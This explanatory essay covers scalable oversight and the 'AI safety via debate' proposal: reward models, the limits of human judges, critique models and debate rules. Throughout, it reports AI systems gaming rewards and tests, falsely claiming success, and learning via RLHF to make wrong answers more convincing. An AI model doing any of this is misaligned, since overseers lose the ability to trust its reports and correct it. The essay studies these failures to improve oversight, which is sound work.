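# AI safety via debate: judging AI outputs that a person cannot check unaided

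## What makes an output impossible for a person to check

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which has won. They proposed this because developers rely on people to say which outputs are good when training AI systems, and this works only as long as people can tell.

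### How human judgement enters training

Much of machine learning depends on a reward signal, a score that training pushes a system to increase. In a board game, the rules determine the score, and a simple program can check who won. Most useful work has no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is not clear what formula could turn the robot's sensor readings into a high score for good scrambled eggs and a low score for bad ones.

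Their solution was to have contractors compare pairs of video clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long. For each pair, a contractor picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot's controller trained against the reward model's scores. All of this ran at the same time, so new behaviour kept producing new clips to compare.

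The reward model gives each clip a total score and predicts a person's choice between two clips from the gap in their scores. If the totals are R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 2 and 1 give about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

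With this method, about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and across the experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. The contractors only had to recognise a backflip, so it did not matter that nobody could have steered the robot's joints through one by hand. Developers now train language models on the same principle. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the process: models do tasks, people state which results they prefer, and those preferences become the training signal.

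Training improves the score, whatever the score measures. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case from Atari games. Researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent to maximize its scores. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

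The researchers could see the collapse because the game has its own score. That score served as ground truth, the correct answer that experimenters know and withhold from the judge. Outside experiments, there is usually no ground truth, so human preferences have to stand in for it. When people mistakenly prefer a worse output, the system earns reward for producing it.

### From demonstrating a task to judging its flaws

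Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can do the easiest tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, so the system can learn them by imitation. A backflip is a step harder because people can judge it but cannot demonstrate it.

Outputs are even harder to check when an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, or when a behaviour is too complicated to understand without help. A person who would never have found the flaw may still recognise it once it is pointed out. One could therefore train a system both to give answers and to report flaws in answers.

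A reported flaw may not be a real one. Suppose one system writes a billing program and another reports that the program crashes whenever a customer has no address. The first replies that an earlier step removes those customers. The person now has to judge the reply, which may also be flawed. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by extending this process to its limit, a full exchange of arguments and counter-arguments.

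All of these steps except imitation assume that checking is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues state this as an assumption and claim it only for "many tasks". They make an exception for a bare yes or no, which can take as much work to check as to produce because there is nothing to inspect except the answer. They think checking becomes the easier task again once the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to come up with.

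### Five obstacles to checking

In 2018, most examples of work that people could not check were hypothetical. Leike and colleagues mentioned machine code, folded proteins, the internal activity of a neural network and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide examples much closer to ordinary office work. These are hard to check for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

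The most obvious obstacle is length. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had 16 copies of its model Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The copies produced 100,000 lines of code for $20,000 without active human intervention, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read it all once.

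Everyday software work is moving the same way. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes made to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to produce without AI. AI models estimated the effort, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the workload does seem to strain reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written.

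More time does not help a reader who lacks the expertise. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison summarises a review of the same compiler by Chris Lattner, the engineer behind several widely used compilers. Lattner judged it closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler. Most people who could install and run the program could not have made or disputed that judgement. The problem also arises in mathematics. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists compelling but false proofs among the errors that leading models already make.

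Sometimes a person cannot check an output because it lacks the necessary evidence. A coding agent may report that it has finished, but the report alone doesn't show what the agent did. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large tasks or tasks that no program can easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. The testers knew that the tasks were impossible, but an ordinary user would have had only the agent's word. Argument alone cannot supply the missing evidence. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

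In other cases the evidence does not exist yet. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike explains that Anthropic's best overall measure of how its models behave is an automated audit, in which one AI agent tries to provoke another model into misbehaving and a third model evaluates the result. Claude also does most of the transcript reading. If such an audit misses something serious, people may discover the error only after the model is released. Bowkis and colleagues think this sets safety assessments apart from most science. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and later experiments corrected them with little harm to anyone. If an assessment of a dangerous AI system is too optimistic, there might be no chance to try again.

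Finally, people may not agree on what counts as success. According to Leike, Claude models have passed the research brainstorming interview of Anthropic's alignment team since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Passing does not establish that their ideas were good, and Leike says his team may not know how to evaluate research taste reliably. Much of the research in this area, including UK AISI's, assumes that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time. That assumption is less obviously safe for a research idea on which good researchers disagree than for a compiler.

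The problem arguably still lies mostly ahead. Leike wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Both statements concern what a capable reader can do with a given output. They do not show that anyone can find time to read everything, and the figures on code review suggest that often nobody has the time.

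### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike distinguished "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues adopted the distinction. A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem. It is fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree, as with deciding what a research paper implies. Tasks can also fall between the two. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capabilities, uses "fuzzy" for anything hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it.

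Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks from difficult ones. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy, because nobody can write down a complete rule for it, yet it is easy to supervise because people recognise buses without trouble. Counting the prime numbers below some enormous number is a precisely defined task, but it can be far too hard for a person. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement errs systematically. They give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. Taken as independent evidence, the papers look overwhelming, but if all ten depend on one unproven theory of how such systems behave, they may be worth little more than one. Weighing them correctly takes judgement, and people are prone to get it wrong.

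Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly divides research into three kinds. Some work aims to raise a number, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate, though humanity has a good record at it. The third kind is conceptual research, which he identifies as part of the reason AI safety research may be especially difficult to evaluate.

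A task with a crisp goal can still involve fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues observe that searching an AI system for bad behaviour, which sounds well defined, requires deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without getting far, and that they do not really know why. People may also overlook this slow progress because, as *Benchmarking Real Work* argues, tasks that are hard to grade rarely make it into benchmarks.

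### What a machine can check

Some outputs are too long or obscure for any person to check, but a computer can check them, so debate adds nothing. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, for example, because the proof is written in a strict formal language. A person only has to confirm that the proved statement is the one they cared about. Code can come close to this if its tests are complete. A function that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in an instant.

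Tests are rarely complete. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, so programmers test a sample and hope the function also works on the rest. Tests also tend to check what a program does but not whether other people can maintain it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared automated test results with the judgement of software maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source software and counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for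 inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, since they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. That caveat does less to weaken the result as evidence about the tests, because they had accepted all of that work.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that this may happen with tests attached to a particular change, because they were written to confirm that change and not to define what any correct solution must do.

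Partial tests become more dangerous when they serve as the reward signal, because a system can raise its score by passing the tests while neglecting the task. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to "hacking test cases". Bowkis and colleagues cite a later Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

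Research on this problem is generally called scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably evaluate alone. The term originally had a narrower sense. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem that thorough evaluation takes too much time. Their example was an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which the robot can pass by hiding the dirt.

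The proposed remedies were ways to train a system with only a small amount of good feedback. In one, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps 10%, and has to learn what predicts the reward on the others. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues is a similar solution. It turned several hundred human choices into a score for every moment of training.

All this rested on the belief that the costly inspection, when carried out, would give the right answer. By 2018 researchers were writing about tasks where it would not. UK AISI now describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when that behaviour is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge". The word "efficiently" retains some of the older meaning, but the institute assumes a model that knows more about the task than the people who rate it.

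Money alone cannot solve that version of the problem. The common strategy is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably, and debate is one of several ways to attempt this. Leike and colleagues proposed another, recursive reward modelling, in which people first train assistants on simpler jobs and then use them to evaluate harder work. In their example, a person evaluating a system that writes fantasy novels would have help from other systems that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

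### An invented case: the job-training study

A government employment office wants to know whether its job-training programme raises people's earnings. It gives an AI agent the records of 1,000 people who took the course and 1,000 similar people who did not. The agent returns a 90-page statistical study with 6,000 lines of code, and concludes that the programme raises yearly earnings by €1,250. An official must accept or reject the study, and if she accepts it, the office will extend the programme nationwide.

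She is not a statistician and does not have the weeks it would take to read the code. The study does not show how many other analyses the agent tried before settling on this one. The effect of a national programme on earnings will take years to emerge, and even statisticians might disagree about whether the second group is a fair comparison.

A single line of code could produce the €1,250. Suppose that 600 of the people who took the course found work and earned €20,000 on average, while 640 of the others found work and earned €18,750. When people who earned nothing are included, the average is €12,000 in both groups, and the course shows no effect on earnings. If one line of code drops everybody without recorded earnings, the comparison becomes €20,000 against €18,750, and the course appears to work. The official could follow this arithmetic in a few minutes, but she would have to know which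 line to look at.

Debate would add a second AI system to argue against the first, and would train both to win the official's verdict. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, the official could rule on the one disputed line without checking the other 5,999.

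## How direct human judgement fails

The official makes a direct judgement if she accepts or rejects the job-training study without help from another AI system. She may get it wrong. Her judgement may also become less reliable if developers use verdicts like hers to train the agent. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, so the agent's remaining mistakes will tend to be those that she and people like her do not notice. A judge whose error rate looks acceptable today may do much worse once the agent has trained on her verdicts.

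### Rising approval without rising accuracy

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The judge accepts 630 of the right answers (90%) and 60 of the 300 wrong ones (20%). Of the 690 answers she accepts, 8.7% are wrong. Without her, 30% would be wrong, so her checking is useful.

The developer now trains the model to win her approval more often. The model could do this by answering more questions correctly or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose it learns only to be more convincing, and she now approves 80% of its wrong answers.

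| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 240 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 87% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 27.6% |

The judge is as careful as before, but the answers she sees have changed. A developer who watches only the approval rate will badly overestimate the model's accuracy. If the judge still accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an approval rate of 87% would mean that about 96% of the answers were right. The model's accuracy would appear to have risen from 70% to 96% when it had not improved at all.

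In practice a model would probably learn both to be right and to sound right, in proportions that depend on the task. If it can find a correct answer, giving that answer may be the easiest way to win approval, but otherwise it can only improve how right its answer sounds.

Random mistakes, such as an occasional misclick, add noise that largely cancels out over thousands of verdicts. But if a judge consistently prefers a confident tone, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores. UK AISI's research agenda addresses consistent errors like this one, and lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among their causes.

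### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues group the weaknesses of human supervision into five bottlenecks. They observe that people make judgements at every stage of training, from choosing the data to overseeing the deployed system, and that researchers have studied the psychology of these judgements surprisingly little.

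The job-training study can illustrate all five bottlenecks. Biased and context-sensitive judgement could lead the official to trust the study more because it is well written, or because she has just read a worse one. Plural and contested values matter when she asks whether €1,250 a year justifies the programme's cost, since reasonable people will disagree. Limited attention and throughput keep her from reading 6,000 lines of code. Limited counterfactual reasoning makes it hard for her to work out what the agent would have reported with a different comparison group. Expertise-limited verification arises because she is not a statistician.

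These weaknesses call for different remedies. A longer deadline would help with the code and do nothing about the disagreement over values.

### People who accepted more wrong answers after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the mechanism in the worked example occurs with real judges. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common name for training a model on human preferences.

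The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

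For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on human ratings of arguments about similar questions, and the other on the general preferences of people comparing chatbots online. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This was similar to how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they used an average of 2.4 simple tests.

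| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

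Training changed the wrong outputs in ways that made the evaluators' usual checks less effective. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests. Wrong programs then passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, against 58.3% for the untrained model's program, yet the students' tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

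Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code behind the reading results and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could not reward correctness. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. Using another language model, the critics estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that part. When they fixed these faults for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. One of the original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not had the whole story either.

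Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only what this experiment shows about ordinary training.

Their objection seems right about the size of the effect, so the figures are a poor guide to how often standard training produces misleading models. They are still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers after training has made the arguments more polished, because the evaluators were real people who had the full passage in front of them. The experiment's faults also resemble the situation that scalable oversight is meant to address, where nobody can check an output and a reward signal normally cannot detect correctness.

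*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements).

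### Explanations that persuade without informing

A judge who cannot check an answer might ask for an explanation. Leike and colleagues, in the reward modelling work described earlier, hoped that explanations would make answers easier to evaluate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. The graduates received eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

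With the answer alone, participants accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, which is barely better than guessing. When a model added an argument that the answer was correct, they accepted more of both, 74.0% and 58.0%. Participants also rated these one-sided explanations as the most helpful. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning accepted 66.0% of the right answers and 51.0% of the wrong ones, somewhat better on both counts than with the answer alone. Those who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, the lowest share of wrong answers in any group.

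This is encouraging for the idea behind debate, but the evidence is limited. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven verdicts. Also, one model wrote both sides of the argument without being trained to win, and neither side could reply to the other.

Knowing that an AI system is usually right may make people worse at judging its outputs. Agreeing with the system becomes a sensible default, so the judge is weakest on the few occasions when the system is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two human studies in which judges could see the output of a system that was usually but not always correct, and concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is far from trivial.

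### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

People also make mistakes in research and programs, and reviewers miss many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI systems' errors will be harder to find, even when the systems are not trying to deceive anyone.

The most important reason is optimisation pressure, the mechanism in the worked example. Training adjusts a model millions of times to gain reviewers' approval, which removes the errors they catch easily and leaves the ones they overlook. Human researchers want approval, but they have not been adjusted in this way to get it.

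AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not make, which reviewers may not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test of whether another model is "scheming", or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The agent names the test file scheming_test.py, and the model under test can read that name. The error is easy to fix, but few reviewers would think to check the file name.

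Errors in AI outputs also tend to be correlated. Ten human research groups have different training and habits, while ten copies of one model share weights and training data. If one copy makes a mistake, the others may repeat it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The volume of work makes checking harder too, because a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts, and reviewers will feel pressure to hurry as it grows.

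Finally, people may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all, because those arguments depend on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from more data than anybody could read. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem mainly in research on systems far more capable than today's. Their other reasons already apply to some degree, but they present their overall conclusion as plausible, not as experimentally established.

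### More time, experts and several raters

More time helps judges who are short of time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. The researchers note that such careful expert judgement is too expensive to use throughout training.

More time is not always enough, either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review short pieces of ChatGPT-written code that contained planted errors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught fewer of the planted errors than AI models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the brevity of the human reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity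 with a particular software library, and to the difficulty of some errors.

People with the relevant knowledge do better. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem at once judged the AI's bare answer correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions also stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue.

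Mitchell and colleagues also return to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do unaided, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. Their position paper draws on studies of many technologies, so it does not measure how fast reviewers of AI outputs lose their skill. But it casts doubt on any plan that assumes human experts will remain as skilled as they are today.

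Another remedy is to ask several people and take the majority verdict, which can help if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three such people each judge as accurately as the invented judge in the worked example. Before training, each accepts 20% of wrong answers, so the chance that at least two of the three accept a given wrong answer is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The majority also accepts 97.2% of right answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 8.7% to 4.4%.

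After training, each judge accepts 80% of wrong answers, and the majority accepts 89.6% of them. Under majority voting, 28.3% of accepted answers are wrong, slightly worse than the 27.6% for one judge. Voting makes a group more reliable only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong on the answers being judged. Real judges also share many biases, so their errors are not independent, and this reduces the benefit of voting even when each judge is usually right.

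Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive answers and factual claims. They kept the items difficult by leaving out tasks that models already did well. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight, the committees were right only 36.7% of the time.

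Bowkis and colleagues consider other ways to improve human judgement, including selecting and training judges carefully, designing interfaces that point to the important decisions, and structuring discussion among reviewers. They expect these to be insufficient for the hardest tasks, because they all leave the judgement to people whose abilities do not grow as models improve.

### Models that write critiques

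A more ambitious remedy is to have an AI system give the judge a critique, which is a statement of what is wrong with an output. The approach relies on flaws being easier to recognise once pointed out than to find. Research on it began well before critics were as capable as they are now.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of a text, with no time limit. Some of them saw up to eight critiques written by a model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the same model, people working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time, compared with 78% for people who saw critiques.

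To check whether people were accepting invented criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Readers given critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted readers'. The critiques therefore helped readers find more real flaws with almost no loss of accuracy, though more than a quarter of the criticisms were invalid in both groups.

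In the same experiments, Saunders and colleagues trained each model both to decide whether an answer had a flaw and to describe the flaw. Their measurements suggest that models could detect flaws they did not describe, and this gap did not clearly close as models became larger. A judge therefore cannot conclude that an answer is sound when a critic reports no flaws.

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to real programming work. They trained a model, CriticGPT, in much the same way as ChatGPT, using human ratings of its critiques as the reward signal. Most of the training examples came from contractors who planted subtle errors in code and described them, so raters could compare the critiques with known errors. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

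They also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers, and reading a critique may itself lead a reviewer to give a lower rating. The results still mean that people had approved, and the developer had trained on, a fair number of answers with serious faults.

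CriticGPT also invented errors, less often than ordinary ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real error but also more likely to include a false one, so making the critic more cautious would also make it miss more real errors. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. People working with CriticGPT found about as many errors as the model alone and invented fewer, which suggests that they rejected some of its false claims.

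The code in these tests was short, and each planted error was confined to one place. McAleese and colleagues did not test errors spread over many parts of a program. They also did not train a new model on the improved ratings, so they could only assume that better error-finding leads to better models.

### What later work found

Later studies confirm that AI help can improve human verdicts, and that much depends on its form. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking facts, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the same risk for critiques, that a rater given a persuasive explanation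 may always defer to it and so add nothing.

Shi and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale. They tested two kinds of help. In the first, a model offered three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the second, it split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5%. People became more accurate on items the model got right, but on items it got wrong, the share of correct human verdicts fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first method and, for a different model, from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second.

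On detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one method of help and 84.9% with the other. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the change. Both methods offered answers instead of criticizing one, so neither was strictly a critique. Even so, the results suggest that average accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight, because it can hold steady or rise while people catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

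AI critics have also been used to review scientific work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which AI systems wrote reviews of submitted papers. In written comments, some participants valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked. Others complained that the reviews contained factual errors and misreadings.

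*Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed the flaw in many pairs, and the order in which they saw the proposals affected their choice. Real proposals usually have several weaknesses and no clean version for comparison, so the researchers regard their results as optimistic.

### Who judges the critique?

A judge with a critic must therefore decide when to believe it. To continue the invented example, suppose that a critic examines the 1,000 answers after training and reports a flaw in 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It makes 240 justified reports and 140 false ones. If the judge ignores the critic, 27.6% of the answers she accepts are still wrong. If she accepts every answer without a report and rejects the rest, only 9.7% of the answers she accepts are wrong, but she rejects a fifth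 of the right answers. To do better, she has to tell the justified reports from the false ones.

The official can sometimes check a critic's claim herself. If the critic says that one line of code drops everybody without earnings, she can repeat the calculation with those people included. But if it says that the two groups in the study differ in a way that invalidates the comparison, she may find that claim as hard to assess as the study itself. Training the critic on her verdicts would also bring back the original problem, because a critic can win her agreement either by finding real flaws or by making invented ones sound convincing.

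McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a single critique may be much weaker than a multi-step procedure such as debate. In their setup, nobody answers the critic, even though the agent that wrote the study might be able to show in two sentences that the groups are comparable after all.

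## How to run a debate

In a debate, the agent that wrote the study can answer its critic, and only one of them can win. Irving and colleagues set out the rules in 2018 for two AI systems, called the debaters, and one human judge.

### The 2018 rules

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
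4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a "zero-sum" game), so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge also needs an instruction for picking the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing whoever "said the most useful true thing". This lets both debaters give the same answer. If the first has already named the best answer, the second would only hurt its own chances by naming a worse one. Both can instead defend the best answer and compete to say the most useful things about it.

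Irving and colleagues let each debater choose which side to take because they did not want to train AI systems explicitly to deceive. A debater who is assigned a side, as a lawyer or a member of a debating society can be, may have to argue for a position they think is wrong.

The 2018 rules also differ from those of competitive debating, where debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Under the 2018 rules, a debater can win by refuting a single argument, however many the opponent made. This keeps debates short, because if every argument and every reply needed an answer, the exchange would soon branch too widely for anyone to follow. Each debater attacks the weakest point it can find, and the judge follows one line of dispute.

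Judges may find this rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and one weaker one, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with the moving argument. Irving and colleagues would instruct her to punish the misleading statement, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

The rule is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They wanted experiments on this approach before relying on it, because people often struggle to judge probabilistic arguments.

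When an answer is too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of how well a central bank's policy worked, each debater commits to its full answer at the start and reveals short passages from either answer during the debate. Debaters can likewise reveal small parts of a long question, such as one about an enormous photograph of the sky. The judge may never see most of the material. Debaters can choose which parts to show but must not be able to alter them.

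A trained system does not have to debate every question it is asked. The debates produce the reward signal during training, as human ratings do in RLHF. If the system has learned that false answers lose, it should give an answer that would hold up when an opponent challenges it, and the user can stop after step 2. The official would then receive only the study and would depend on the training having worked. She could still ask for a live debate if the decision were important enough.

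### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. If the claim is true, they hope that debate has an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy.

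"AI safety via debate" explores the idea with a simple game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The players can describe the photograph and draw rectangles on a blank background, and each may reveal one pixel per game.

Suppose the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, so he says that the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar then has to make up a claim about those pixels too, and each false claim has to fit the rest of the picture. Eventually the players disagree about a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it.

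Letting each player reveal one pixel is enough, mainly because the threat of a reveal deters lying. If a player lies about a pixel's colour, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can treat a claim as true when the opponent doesn't reveal the pixel.

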